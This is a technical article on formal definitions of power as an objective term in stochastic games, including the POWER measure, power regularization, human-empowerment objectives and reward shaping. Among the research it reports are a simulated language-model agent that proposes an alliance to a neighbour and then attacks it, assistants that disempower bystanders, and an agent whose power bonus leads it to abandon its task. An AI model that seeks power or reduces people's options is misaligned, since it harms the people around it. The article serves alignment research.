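# Power as a utility term in stochastic games: formal definitions and whether they are well defined

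## Stochastic games, policies and the example used throughout

A stochastic game is a model of several agents who act at the same time in a shared situation, which then changes at random, with probabilities that depend on all their actions. Lloyd Shapley published the model in 1953, and *Stochastic games* (Solan and Vieille, 2015) describes it as the first general dynamic model of a game. Computer scientists who train several learning agents together use the same model and often call it a "Markov game".

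In the ordinary version, each agent's objective is its task reward alone, a number that the game's designer assigns to situations and actions before anyone decides how to behave. Some AI safety researchers add power to this objective or replace the reward with it. This may be the agent's own power, the power other agents have over it, or the power a human keeps while an AI acts nearby. An objective can include power only if power is a number that can be computed from the game, and researchers have proposed several ways to compute it. It is not obvious that these numbers are well defined, because in a game with several agents, each agent's power depends on how all of them behave.

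### The model and its vocabulary

A finite stochastic game consists of:

- a set of agents, with i standing for any one of them;
- a finite set S of states, where a state s describes the whole shared situation;
- for each agent a finite set Aᵢ of actions, with a joint action a being one action from each agent;
- a transition kernel P(s′ | s, a), the probability that the next state is s′ if the agents take joint action a in state s;
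- for each agent a task reward Rᵢ(s, a);
- a discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, which multiplies a reward t steps away by γᵗ, so that later rewards count for less.

A policy πᵢ(aᵢ | s) gives the probability that agent i takes action aᵢ in state s. The policy is stationary, meaning that it depends only on the current state. A policy profile π is one policy for each agent, and π₋ᵢ stands for the policies of all agents except i.

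Once the profile is fixed, the future is an ordinary random process, and each agent can work out what it expects to receive. That expectation is the value function:

Vᵢ(s, π) = E[ Rᵢ(s₀, a₀) + γRᵢ(s₁, a₁) + γ²Rᵢ(s₂, a₂) + … ], starting from s₀ = s with everyone following π.

This is the agent's task utility. It also satisfies a recursion, which is how people usually compute it:

Vᵢ(s, π) = Σₐ π(a | s) [ Rᵢ(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) Vᵢ(s′, π) ]

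where π(a | s) is the product of the individual agents' probabilities. In words, the value of a state is the expected reward now plus the discounted value of wherever play goes next. With γ below 1 the sum is always finite. A reward of 1 at every step with γ = 0.9 adds up to 10, and multiplying by (1 − γ) brings this back to 1. *On the Complexity of Stationary Nash Equilibria* (2025) uses this normalisation to keep payoffs on the same scale as rewards, and it makes small examples much easier to read.

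A best response is a policy that does as well as possible against fixed policies of the others. Formally, πᵢ is in the set BR(π₋ᵢ) if

Vᵢ(s, (πᵢ, π₋ᵢ)) ≥ Vᵢ(s, (πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ)) for every state s and every alternative policy πᵢ′.

BR is a set because several policies can tie for best. Finding a member of it is a single-agent problem. If the others' policies do not change, agent i can average their actions into the transition probabilities,

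P(s′ | s, aᵢ, π₋ᵢ) = Σ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) P(s′ | s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ), summing over the others' actions a₋ᵢ,

and do the same with the rewards. What remains is a Markov decision process, the one-agent version of the model, and *Blackwell-Nash Equilibrium for Discrete and Continuous Time Stochastic Games* (2016) relies on the fact that such a process always has an optimal stationary policy.

A Nash equilibrium is a profile π in which πᵢ ∈ BR(π₋ᵢ) for every agent i, so no agent gains by changing only its own policy. Fink proved in 1964 that every finite discounted stochastic game has at least one equilibrium in stationary policies. *Best-Response Dynamics and Fictitious Play in Identical-Interest and Zero-Sum Stochastic Games* (2021) concludes from his proof that one can test whether a stationary profile is an equilibrium by checking only deterministic deviations. In a small game, there are few of these to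 check.

### The gate game

The gate game has two agents, and only one move matters. In that move, agent 1 names one of four rooms and agent 2 sets a gate simultaneously, so neither can react to the other's choice.

If the gate is open, agent 1 enters the room it named. If the gate is shut, agent 1 goes to room 1 whichever room it named. If the gate is part-open, agent 1 enters the room it named unless that was room 4, in which case it goes to room 1. Once agent 1 is in a room, it stays there, and no later action by either agent matters.

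The start gives no reward, discounting begins on arrival, and values include the factor (1 − γ). The value of staying in a room forever is therefore that room's reward, and agent 1's value at the start is the expected reward of the room where it ends up.

Even with fixed rewards, this small game can have Nash equilibria with different values. Suppose both agents get 1 if agent 1 ends up in room 4 and 0 otherwise. In one equilibrium, agent 1 names room 4 and agent 2 opens the gate, so both get 1. In another, agent 1 names room 2 and agent 2 shuts the gate, so both get 0. Neither agent can then do better by changing only its own action, because naming room 4 with the gate shut still leads to room 1, and opening the gate only lets agent 1 into room 2.

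For most purposes the room rewards stay unspecified and only agent 2's behaviour varies. In profile A, agent 2 opens the gate with probability 0.85 and shuts it with probability 0.15. In profile B, agent 2 always part-opens it. Each specifies only agent 2's half of a full policy profile. Many definitions of power supply agent 1's half, because they consider what agent 1 could do across a range of goals. A and B are two environments that agent 1 might face, and neither needs to be an equilibrium.

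Averaging agent 2's behaviour into the transition probabilities gives the following.

| Agent 1 names | Where it ends up under A | Where it ends up under B |
|---|---|---|
| Room 1 | Room 1 for certain | Room 1 for certain |
| Room 2 | Room 2 with probability 0.85, room 1 with 0.15 | Room 2 for certain |
| Room 3 | Room 3 with probability 0.85, room 1 with 0.15 | Room 3 for certain |
| Room 4 | Room 4 with probability 0.85, room 1 with 0.15 | Room 1 for certain |

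*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) also represents each of its one-step test environments as a matrix giving the probability of each outcome for each human action. For a game this short, the matrix contains everything relevant to agent 1's prospects.

A and B are easy to compare once a task reward is given. If only room 4 gives a reward, agent 1's best response to A is to name room 4, for a value of 0.85, while under B it gets 0 whatever policy it uses. If only room 2 gives a reward, agent 1's best-response value is 0.85 under A and 1 under B. But an agent's power is supposed to be something it has before anyone specifies which room it wants, and the value function doesn't measure that.

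### Adding power to the objective

The general form of an objective with a power term is

Uᵢ(s, π) = Vᵢ(s, π) + λ · powerᵢ(s, π).

Li and Dennis (2023), in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, write an agent's objective as task utility plus a power term with weight λ. The weight sets how much task utility the agent will give up for a unit of power. At λ = 0.5, it will give up one unit of task utility for anything more than two units of power. λ therefore has units whenever power and reward do. If the power term is in bits, λ is in reward per bit, and if all the task rewards are multiplied by ten, λ must be too to leave behaviour unchanged.

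The formula doesn't specify whose power it refers to or whether more of it is good. People have made these choices differently because they wanted to use the objective for different purposes.

One use of a power term is to model agents that seek power. The best-known formal work on power-seeking, *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), has no such term. It proved that in Markov decision processes with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep a range of options available, so the tendency arises from the task reward alone. Putting a positive λ on the agent's own power is cruder, because it assumes that the agent wants power, but it lets the modeller study what follows when other agents are present. *Human Values Matter* (2026) does something similar without the mathematics, in a simulated town of language-model agents. In one log,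 an agent with "power" among its values proposes an alliance to a neighbour that is short of cash, then attacks that neighbour. The log was picked as representative, but a single example can't establish how common the behaviour is. It also contains no measure of the agent's power, which a formal term would have to provide.

Li and Dennis had the opposite aim of limiting the power that others hold over an agent. In their motivating example, members of a team can work separately or form an assembly line. The line is faster, but any member can halt it by failing or turning hostile. An agent that cares only about task reward joins the line. Li and Dennis therefore make the power term negative, so an agent loses utility in proportion to the harm a teammate could do to it. For a large enough λ, the agent prefers to work separately.

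The third use is to make an AI preserve the power of humans, and here the task reward can be dropped entirely. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026), the AI receives no external reward, and its whole objective is a long-run aggregate of how much power the humans around it have. It does not know what the humans want or try to find out. The paper's working hypothesis is that an AI that keeps many possible goals within people's reach will be both safe and useful without that knowledge.

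Even a precisely defined objective of this last kind depends heavily on which people it covers. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) introduces a set of gridworlds, simple worlds made of squares, that contain a user, an assistant and a bystander. The researchers train the assistant to help the user and measure the bystander's power only afterwards. They report that what the assistant learns generally disempowers others.

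### Four questions inside "well defined"

The question of whether a power term is well defined can be split into four separate questions, and a definition can succeed on some and fail on others.

The most basic question is whether the expression has a finite value for every state and every policy profile. Task utility does, given bounded rewards and γ below 1, but a power term may not. Some definitions take the logarithm of a sum of probabilities, one for each goal an agent might pursue. In the gate game, suppose the only goal on the list is to reach room 4 and agent 2 part-opens the gate. The sum is then 0, and its logarithm is minus infinity. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues accept this possibility in their own version of such a measure, where it does not undermine the theorem they want to prove. In an objective it would be a serious problem, since no finite amount of task utility can offset it.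 An earlier paper by Heitzig and Potham (2025), *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, avoids the problem by requiring a list of goals so wide that every possible course of events satisfies at least one.

A finite value may still not be unique. A power term that uses only the profile in force has a single value, but it can have several if its definition refers to other behaviour, such as what the agents would do in equilibrium if agent 1 wanted room 4. The gate game with a shared reward for room 4 has an equilibrium worth 1 and another worth 0, so "the value agent 1 would get in equilibrium" could mean either number, and the definition needs a rule for choosing between them. Heitzig and Potham (2025) avoid this choice by having the AI first compute a model of each human's behaviour, from fixed beliefs about other people and a worst-case assumption about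 the AI, and only then compute its own policy. They give the non-uniqueness of equilibria as one reason for this order. The drawback is that the term now describes modelled humans, who may not behave like the real ones.

When every agent's objective includes a power term, the game may have no equilibrium, meaning no profile in which each policy is a best response to the others. Fink's theorem, the standard existence result, covers games in which each agent's payoff comes from rewards fixed in advance. Li and Dennis point out that a power term makes the payoff a function of the strategies themselves, so the theorem no longer applies directly. They prove existence separately for their own term, but some games with power terms have no equilibrium. This failure is independent of the first two, because a game can lack an equilibrium even when its power term has exactly one finite value everywhere.

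The last question is whether two values of the term measure the same thing, so that one can meaningfully be called larger. One may want to compare an agent's power under two profiles, the power of two different agents, or the verdicts of two definitions. The term can have a value in each case without the comparison being meaningful. Heitzig and Potham (2026) build their measure from quantities between 0 and 1, close to probabilities of reaching a goal, partly because utilities have no natural scale and one person's could outweigh everyone else's. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026), which concerns a human who takes advice from an AI, sets stricter requirements, including that the AI's measured power be exactly zero when its messages have no causal effect, and that the human's power be a quantity whose values can be subtracted to obtain a loss.

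Some pairs of options may also have no correct ranking by power. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, proves that no notion of power that is useful for nearly any final goal can rank all the options an agent might face. A numerical power term ranks every pair, so some of its rankings must come from choices made in the definition, and an agent that maximises the term will act on those rankings too.

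The main definitions disagree about whether profile A or profile B leaves agent 1 more powerful. Under A, agent 1 can try for any of the four rooms, but when it tries for any of three of them, it has a 15% chance of ending up in room 1 instead. Under B, it is certain to reach whichever of three rooms it chooses, but it can never reach the fourth. Heitzig and Potham (2026) hold that a person who can choose between two certain outcomes has more power than one who can choose between two coin tosses. This is a reason to favour reliability, but it does not determine how much reliability would make up for losing a room.

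## How a power term differs from a task reward

Task rewards are fixed in advance, so a record of play is enough to work out what each agent earned. A power term measures what an agent could do, or what others could do to it, which often depends on policies as well as on the state. Adding a power term also changes the agent's objective, and the effect on behaviour depends on whose power the term measures and whether it rewards or penalises that power.

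### What the number depends on

Power terms fall into four kinds, according to what one has to know to compute them for a given agent.

- (a) The state alone. Guaranteed value, the utility an agent can secure whatever the others do, is of this kind. In the gate game, agent 1's guaranteed value is the reward of room 1, because agent 1 can always name room 1 and agent 2 can always shut the gate.
- (b) The state and the others' policies. The best value agent 1 could get if only room 4 paid is 0.85 in profile A and 0 in profile B, whichever room it actually names.
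- (c) The agent's own policy as well. If only room 4 pays and agent 2 opens the gate, agent 2 could cost agent 1 its whole reward by shutting it, but only if agent 1 names room 4. This is the one-step adversarial power of Li and Dennis.
- (d) How the others would respond in equilibrium. An example is the value agent 1 would get in equilibrium if it wanted room 4, which is 0 if agent 2 wants to keep it out and either 0 or 1 if agent 2 wants it there too.

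Equilibrium values are unambiguous in some games. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014) note in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* that when two players in a one-shot game have exactly opposed payoffs, each player's expected payoff is the same in every equilibrium.

A record of play is often not enough to compute a power term. Suppose agent 2 opens the gate and agent 1 names room 4 and walks in. If room 4 gives a reward of 1, the task reward is 1 regardless of anything else about the agents. But agent 1's best value against agent 2's policy depends on how likely agent 2 was to open the gate, and a single run doesn't show that probability. One-step adversarial power depends on what would have happened if agent 2 had shut the gate. In practice, one of Li and Dennis's training methods searches for the action by which a teammate would do the most damage,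 and it needs a simulator that they can reset to the same state to try the alternatives.

### Power as a means and power as an end

An agent that maximises task reward alone already takes the usefulness of power into account. For example, suppose an agent is in a hub with doors to four rooms, none of which it can leave after entering. One room, equally likely to be any of the four, will give a reward of 1 per step, and the agent will learn which after one step. It can enter a room now, with a one in four chance of being right, or wait and then enter the right one. With γ = 0.9 and values multiplied by (1 − γ), entering now is worth 0.225 and waiting is worth 0.81. The difference of 0.585 is the value of keeping its options open, and the ordinary optimal value includes all of it. Adding a power term would count the same options again, as valuable in themselves.

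The effect is easiest to see when the options have no use. If the agent in the same hub with four rooms knows from the start that room 2 gives a reward of 1 per step and that the hub and the other rooms give none, then on task reward alone it should enter room 2 immediately.

The next step is to add POWER, the average of the best values an agent could get across many possible reward functions. Suppose each of the five states has a reward drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1. From the hub, the agent can go to the state with the highest reward, or stay if that is the hub, so its expected reward is the expected maximum of five draws, 5/6. In a permanent room it can get only that room's reward, which is 1/2 on average. The hub's value is an instance of a general result from Turner and colleagues. A state's POWER equals the expected maximum reward if the agent can go from it to every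 state in one step with certainty and can remain in each of them.

If the agent receives its task reward plus λ times the POWER of its current state at every step, then

- staying in the hub gives 0 + (5/6)λ per step;
- being in room 2 gives 1 + (1/2)λ per step.

The hub is better when λ/3 is greater than 1, so for any λ above 3 the agent stays there forever and never does its task. Below 3 it enters room 2 at once, as it would without the power term. The discount factor doesn't affect this threshold. The agent never does a little less of its task in exchange for a little more power, so a designer who raised λ gradually would see no effect until the agent stopped doing its task entirely.

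The threshold also depends on rooms that are irrelevant to the task. With n rooms, POWER in the hub is (n + 1)/(n + 2), and the agent abandons the task once λ exceeds 2(n + 2)/n. This threshold is 6 for one room, 3 for four and 2.04 for a hundred. The extra rooms give no reward, so they leave the agent's optimal task value unchanged, but they raise POWER in the hub. The conflict comes entirely from goals that the agent does not have. If one computed POWER using only the task reward, it would be 1 in both the hub and room 2, and the agent would go to work for any positive λ.

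All of this assumes that the agent collects the power term at every step. The general formula in the previous section, task utility plus λ · power, does not specify whether "power" means the power of the starting state or a total over the states that follow. If it means the POWER of the starting state, it is a constant that the agent's policy cannot affect, so it does not change the agent's behaviour. Li and Dennis considered penalising power only at the initial state but rejected the idea for a different reason. Their measure depends on policies, so the penalty would have some effect, but after a teammate had misbehaved, the agent would have no further incentive to limit that teammate's power over it. The agent would go back to trusting teammates just when it had evidence against doing so. Li and Dennis therefore apply the objective from every state, including states that the agents would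 never reach if everyone followed their policies.

The double-counting argument has an important limit, which is that the task value includes everything power is worth only if the agent calculates that value with the right probabilities. An agent that takes its teammates' policies as given assigns no probability to a teammate breaking down or turning hostile, so its task value contains nothing for protection against this. Here a power term can supply something missing. In a one-step game, suppose that a teammate follows its policy with probability 1 − λ and does its worst with probability λ. The agent's expected task utility is then

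(1 − λ)V + λ(V − power) = V − λ · power,

where "power" is the most the teammate could take away. This is the objective of Li and Dennis, who use a construction of this sort for longer games in their existence proof. On this reading, a λ between 0 and 1 is a probability of failure, and the agent still cares about power only as a means. No similar reading is available for the hub, where nothing can go wrong and the agent already knows which room pays.

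### Power-seeking without a power term

The agents in the theorems of Turner and colleagues have only a task reward, and they behave differently from agents with a power term. The hub example shows this if we add a foyer with one door to the hub and another to a fifth permanent room. The rewards are drawn uniformly as before, and the agents care almost entirely about the long run. The fifth room is the best place to end up in one case in six, so five agents in six go to the hub, which has more POWER. But four-fifths of those want the hub's options only to reach the room they prefer, so they leave immediately and their POWER drops from 5/6 to 1/2. An agent with a power term and a λ above 3, whose task is room 2, goes to the hub and stays there.

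An agent keeping its options open is weak evidence that its objective contains a power term, since agents without one often do the same. Its behavior once it no longer needs those options for its task is more informative.

Turner and colleagues define "most" in their results by taking a reward function and considering every way of reassigning its rewards to different states. An inequality holds for most of these versions if at least as many satisfy it as satisfy the reverse. This definition counts reward functions, and they acknowledge that designers do not pick reward functions at random. But they add that it may be hard to specify one that avoids the bad kinds of power-seeking.

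They also show that optimal actions are not power-seeking by definition. In one of their small environments, one action leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and the other to a state with POWER 2/3, but the first is optimal for only a third of uniformly drawn reward functions. An agent that sought POWER for its own sake could take the first action even when it is suboptimal for the task reward.

### A bonus that leaves behaviour unchanged

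Reinforcement learning researchers have long added extra rewards to help agents learn, a practice called reward shaping. They usually do this because the task reward comes late. A football-playing agent rewarded only for scoring has little to learn from until it scores. But careless bonuses can change what the agent learns to do. In a 1998 experiment, an agent that earned a bonus for riding a bicycle towards a goal learned to ride in circles to collect the bonus repeatedly. An agent that stays in the hub to collect POWER has the same problem.

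Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids it. Give each state a number Φ(s), its potential, and on every move from s to s′ add

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

They proved that this bonus leaves optimal policies unchanged, and that no other form of bonus is guaranteed to do so without further assumptions about the environment. The course notes *Reward Shaping* credit Porteus with an earlier result of this type, from 1975.

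The proof that it is harmless takes one line. In the discounted total, each state's potential appears once with a plus sign when the agent arrives and once with a minus sign, at the same discount, when it moves on. Everything cancels except the potential of the first state:

Σₜ γᵗ[γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = −Φ(s₀).

Let Φ be λ · POWER and γ be 0.9. Staying in the hub adds about −0.083λ per step. Entering a room adds about −0.383λ once, because the agent loses power, and remaining there adds −0.05λ per step. The discounted total is −(5/6)λ either way, so the agent enters room 2 for every value of λ.

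The result carries over to stochastic games. Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, proved that any number of agents can receive such bonuses, each with its own potential, without changing the set of Nash equilibria. Shaping subtracts the same amount from agent i's utility whatever policy it uses, so its best responses stay the same. Lu and colleagues proved this in a different way and also proved a converse. If the bonus does not have this form, there may be some transition probabilities and rewards for which an equilibrium of the shaped game is not an equilibrium of the original. But such a bonus need not change every game. For example, the POWER term in the hub is not potential-based, and it changes nothing while λ is below 3.

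Preserving the set of equilibria does not guarantee the same behaviour, because learning agents can reach a different equilibrium in the set. Devlin and Kudenko tested this with two agents that could take a safe payoff of 9 or try to coordinate, for 10 if their actions matched and −10 if they did not. Without shaping, the agents learned to coordinate in 72% of runs. A potential that favoured coordination raised this to 100%. A potential that favoured mismatching lowered it to 0%, but the agents learned to take the safe payoff, which is also an equilibrium, rather than to mismatch. They did learn to mismatch when the researchers replaced the potential with plain bonuses for entering certain states, including 30 for the mismatch state. That bonus raised the value of a mismatch to 20 and made it an equilibrium. A power term collected at every step is a plain bonus of this kind.

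All these proofs treat Φ as a function of the state alone. *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2012) extends the result to potentials that change over time, even randomly and without ever converging, provided that the bonus uses each state's potential at the time the agent visits it. The total shift is then −Φ(s₀, t₀), where Φ(s₀, t₀) is the first state's potential at the starting time. This extension is useful for power because an agent's power may change as the other agents learn.

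If the potential depends on policies, the bonuses for a fixed profile π still add up to −Φ(s₀, π). When Φ depends only on the state and the others' policies, agent i can't affect this amount by changing its own policy, so its best responses and the game's equilibria don't change. The same holds for a potential based on a hypothetical equilibrium, once a rule has selected which one, because agent i's actual policy doesn't affect it.

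But if Φ depends on agent i's own policy, the amount left over varies with what agent i does, and the guarantee fails. Suppose only room 4 gives a reward, agent 2 opens the gate, and Φ is μ times agent 2's one-step adversarial power over agent 1. In normalised units, naming room 4 is worth 1 − μ after shaping, because agent 2 could then take away a reward of 1, while naming room 2 is worth 0. When μ is above 1, agent 1 therefore stops going for the only rewarded room. The potential also enters with a minus sign, so a designer who meant Φ to reward some policy-dependent form of power would instead penalise it at the starting state.

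Potential-based shaping is therefore of little use if a power term is meant to change which policies are optimal. In a single-agent problem, a term that changes the optimal policies can never raise task utility, because the original optimal policies already maximized it. In a game, such a term can sometimes raise task utility, as the gate game shows when agent 2's utility depends on agent 1's power.

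### Whose power, and with what sign

Suppose we measure agent 1's power by the number of rooms it could be certain of reaching, which is 4 if the gate is open, 3 if it is part-open and 1 if it is shut. Adding this measure to agent 1's own objective does not change what agent 1 does, because the measure depends on the gate, which agent 1 does not control. If the measure is in agent 2's objective instead, it depends on agent 2's own policy, so agent 2 has a reason to act on it. The kind of dependence is therefore determined by both the measure and the agent whose objective contains it, and this measure is of kind (b) for agent 1 and kind (c) for agent 2.

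With no other reward, agent 2 opens the gate if the weight on the power term is positive and shuts it if the weight is negative. Earlier experiments with empowerment, which measures power in bits, found a similar reversal. Turner and colleagues cite work in which an agent that minimised a human's empowerment acted as an adversary, and other work in which agents that maximised it were helpful.

A negative weight on another agent's power need not make an agent hostile. In Li and Dennis's work, agents can reduce their teammates' power over them by changing their own behaviour. In the gate game, agent 1 can name room 1, where agent 2's choice makes no difference, and agent 2 can still do what it likes with the gate. By contrast, an agent that penalised agent 1's general ability to reach rooms would have to take rooms away from agent 1.

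Seeking power for oneself may or may not harm others. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal policies for agents that care about the distant future tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of others, but they say they do not yet formally understand when or why seeking POWER disempowers other agents. In their theorems, other agents are part of the environment, so the theorems cannot answer this question.

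A positive weight on another agent's power can improve the outcome for everyone. In the bad equilibrium of the gate game with a shared reward for room 4, agent 1 names room 2 and agent 2 shuts the gate. If agent 2 puts any positive weight on the number of rooms open to agent 1, shutting the gate is no longer a best response. Agent 2 opens it, agent 1 names room 4, and both get their full task reward. The power term doesn't count anything twice here, because the agents had failed to coordinate, and neither could have fixed that alone.

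If the agents' interests conflict, the same term can preserve the wrong options. Suppose agent 1 wants room 4 and names it, but agent 2 loses 1 if agent 1 gets in. Agent 2 scores 4λ − 1 if it opens the gate, 3λ if it part-opens it and λ if it shuts it. For any λ between 0 and 1, agent 2 therefore part-opens the gate, which leaves agent 1 able to enter three rooms it has no use for but not room 4.

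## Power as the value an agent could attain, averaged over goals

Counting only the rooms that agent 1 is certain to reach leaves out a room it would reach 85% of the time. POWER partly counts such a room, because it averages the reward the agent could expect over many possible goals. The hub example was a simple case in which the agent could reach every state in one step. The full definition also covers slow and uncertain routes, and researchers have since extended it to situations with several agents.

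### From average optimal value to POWER

Turner and colleagues begin with a Markov decision process that has no task reward, together with a probability distribution D over reward functions. Each reward function R gives a number R(s) to every state and stands for one goal the agent might have. V*_R(s, γ) is the most discounted reward that any policy can earn from s under R. The average of this optimal value over D is already a rough measure of power, since it is high wherever the agent could do well at many goals. Turner and colleagues adjust it to get

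POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[ V*_R(s, γ) − R(s) ], with R drawn from D.

The definition of POWER subtracts R(s) from the optimal value because the agent is already in s and gets that reward whatever it does. Suppose state X has reward 1 under every reward function and state Y always has reward 0. Both lead after one step to the same state, which the agent can never leave and whose reward is uniform between 0 and 1. The agent has no choices in either X or Y, but with γ = 0.9 the average optimal value, multiplied by (1 − γ), is 0.55 in X and 0.45 in Y. After the subtraction, both have POWER 1/2. If every state's reward has the same distribution, the subtraction removes the same amount from each state on average and doesn't change their ranking.

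The factor (1 − γ) is the same normalisation as in the gate game, and it turns the discounted total into a weighted average of rewards. Without it, average optimal value would usually grow without limit as γ approaches 1. Dividing by γ corrects for the missing first reward, since every reward that remains after the subtraction is at least one step away and carries at least one factor of γ. The definition is therefore equivalent to

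POWER(s, γ) = E[ max over π of the expected value of (1 − γ) V^π_R(s′, γ) ],

where s′ is the state the agent moves to next. In words, POWER is the best normalised value the agent could get from the next step onwards, averaged over goals.

POWER is an average of rewards, so if all rewards lie between b and c, POWER does too. Turner and colleagues assume bounded rewards to keep POWER finite, though in a finite environment it would be enough for each state's reward to have a finite average absolute value. Without some such condition, POWER can be infinite. For example, if the reward of a state s is 2ᵏ with probability 1/2ᵏ for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, its average reward is infinite, and so is the POWER of any state from which the agent can reach s.

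In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) proves that when rewards are drawn independently from a single continuous distribution, POWER is never below the mean of that distribution. He also proves that, for γ strictly between 0 and 1, POWER equals the mean only if the agent's choices do not affect where it goes. With uniform rewards, an agent with no control has POWER 1/2 rather than 0.

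POWER also takes account of what an agent must give up to get what it wants. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, the agent can stay in a state P or step to a neighbouring state Q, from which it must return to P. If Q has the higher reward, the agent can collect it only every other step. With uniform rewards, it gets the better of two draws on odd steps, which is 2/3 on average, and P's own reward on even steps, which is 1/2 on average. The weighted average is

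POWER(P, γ) = (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ),

or about 0.588 at γ = 0.9. If the agent could stay in Q, the figure would be 2/3. The formula also shows that a more patient agent can have less POWER in the same state, since the value falls from 2/3 to 7/12 as γ goes from 0 to 1.

The maximum in the definition covers every policy, including policies the agent could never find. Some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, but Turner and colleagues think it wrong to say that a ticket buyer has the power to win. They therefore define a variant that uses, for each goal, the policy the agent would actually follow, so an agent can gain power just by learning. Their example environment has five possible end states, two of which can each be reached only by one action among an astronomically large number of others. With uniform rewards and γ = 1, the variant equals 1/2 for an agent that acts at random, 3/4 for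 one that can find the three easy end states and 5/6 for one that can find all five.

### Short and long horizons

The formula gives no value at γ = 0 or γ = 1, so Turner and colleagues define POWER there as a limit. They show that the limits exist by proving that POWER is Lipschitz continuous in γ, which means that for some constant L

|POWER(s, γ) − POWER(s, γ′)| ≤ L |γ − γ′|.

The proof starts with a fixed policy and reward function, for which the value is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. The denominator can be zero only at γ = 1, and the factor (1 − γ) cancels that zero, so the normalised value has a bounded slope. Because there are finitely many deterministic policies and rewards are bounded, a single bound on the slope holds for all of these policies. Taking the best policy for each goal and then averaging over goals cannot make the slope steeper. POWER is therefore continuous in γ,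 even where the best policy changes abruptly.

A three-by-three grid illustrates POWER at the two extremes of the discount factor γ. The agent can move one cell up, down, left or right, or stay where it is, and each cell has an independent uniform reward. At γ = 0 only the next step counts. The agent can be in any of three cells after one step from a corner, four from the middle of an edge and five from the centre, so POWER is 3/4, 4/5 and 5/6 respectively. At γ = 1 the time spent travelling doesn't matter. The agent can walk to the best of the nine cells from anywhere and stay there, so POWER is 9/10 in every cell.

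This is an instance of a general result. Turner calls an environment communicating if every state can reach every other with positive probability, and he proves that all states of such an environment have the same POWER at γ = 1. If the environment is finite, an agent that keeps trying to get from s to s′ will eventually succeed with probability 1. It can then act as if it had started at s′, and the delay doesn't affect a long-run average. POWER at s is therefore at least as high as at s′, and the same argument works in the other direction.

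The one-way version of the argument implies that, at γ = 1, an agent can never raise its POWER by moving to a state it is certain to reach, because its current POWER already includes everything it could do from there. The agent can avoid losing POWER, but only chance can raise it. If chance is about to send the agent to a state with either high or low POWER, its POWER beforehand is an average of the two, so reaching the better state raises it.

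This is almost true for γ close to 1. Turner and colleagues show that if an agent can move with certainty between two states in one step, in either direction, their POWER differs by at most (c − b)(1 − γ), where b and c are the lowest and highest possible rewards. Neighbouring cells of the grid therefore differ by at most 0.01 at γ = 0.99. The hub and the permanent rooms in the earlier example differ by 1/3 at every γ, because the agent cannot return to the hub. A power term based on POWER therefore gives a patient agent a strong reason to avoid irreversible losses of options but hardly any to avoid reversible ones.

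### Other players' strategies as part of the situation

When other agents are present, V*_R is well defined only once we specify how they behave. Alexander Turner (username TurnTrout), the lead author of the original work on POWER, first considered defining POWER as what a player could achieve if everyone else did their best to stop it. In the gate game, this would give agent 1 a POWER of 1/2 whatever agent 2 did, since agent 1 can guarantee only room 1. *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, by Jacob Stavrianos (username midco) and Turner (2021), instead holds the other players' strategies fixed and averages the best reward a player could get against them.

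Their setting is a Bayesian game, a one-shot game in which each player has private information.

1. Chance gives each player i a type tᵢ, from a joint distribution that all the players know. The type determines what the player wants.
2. The players choose actions simultaneously, each knowing only its own type. A strategy σᵢ gives player i's action probabilities for each type it might have.
3. Player i receives a reward rᵢ(tᵢ, a), where a is the joint action.

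Let fᵢ(tᵢ, aᵢ, σ₋ᵢ) be player i's expected reward if it has type tᵢ and takes action aᵢ while the others follow their strategies σ₋ᵢ. The expectation allows for player i's uncertainty about the others' types and for any randomness in their actions. Then

POWER(i, σ) = E[ max over aᵢ of fᵢ(tᵢ, aᵢ, σ₋ᵢ) ], averaging over tᵢ.

The definition now averages over the player's own types instead of the distribution D. The player's strategy σᵢ does not appear on the right-hand side, so only the other players' strategies affect its POWER.

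### Constant-sum games

A game is constant-sum if the players' rewards add up to the same number c for every combination of types and actions. midco and TurnTrout prove that in such a game the players' POWERs add up to at least c, and to exactly c if and only if the strategies form a Nash equilibrium.

1. For any player i and type tᵢ, the best action does at least as well as the mixture of actions that σᵢ prescribes. The maximum of fᵢ over actions is therefore at least the average of fᵢ when player i follows σᵢ.
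2. Averaging this over types gives POWER(i, σ) ≥ uᵢ(σ), where uᵢ(σ) is the reward player i actually expects when everyone follows σ.
3. Adding up over the players gives Σᵢ POWER(i, σ) ≥ Σᵢ uᵢ(σ).
4. The rewards add up to c in every outcome, so the expected rewards also add up to c. Hence Σᵢ POWER(i, σ) ≥ c.
5. The two sides are equal only if they are equal in step 1 for every player and every type that can occur. This happens exactly when each strategy uses only best actions, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium in a Bayesian game.

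The total exceeds c by the sum of what each player could gain by changing only its own strategy. Only step 4 uses the constant-sum assumption, so in any game, a player's POWER at a Nash equilibrium is its expected reward there.

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. Player 1 gets 1 if the coins match and −1 if they don't, and player 2 gets the opposite, so c is 0. Suppose both always show heads. Player 1's best response is to keep showing heads, and player 2's is to switch to tails. Each best response earns a reward of 1, so each player has POWER 1 and the total is 2. At the equilibrium, both players show heads half the time and every action has an expected reward of 0, so the total is 0.

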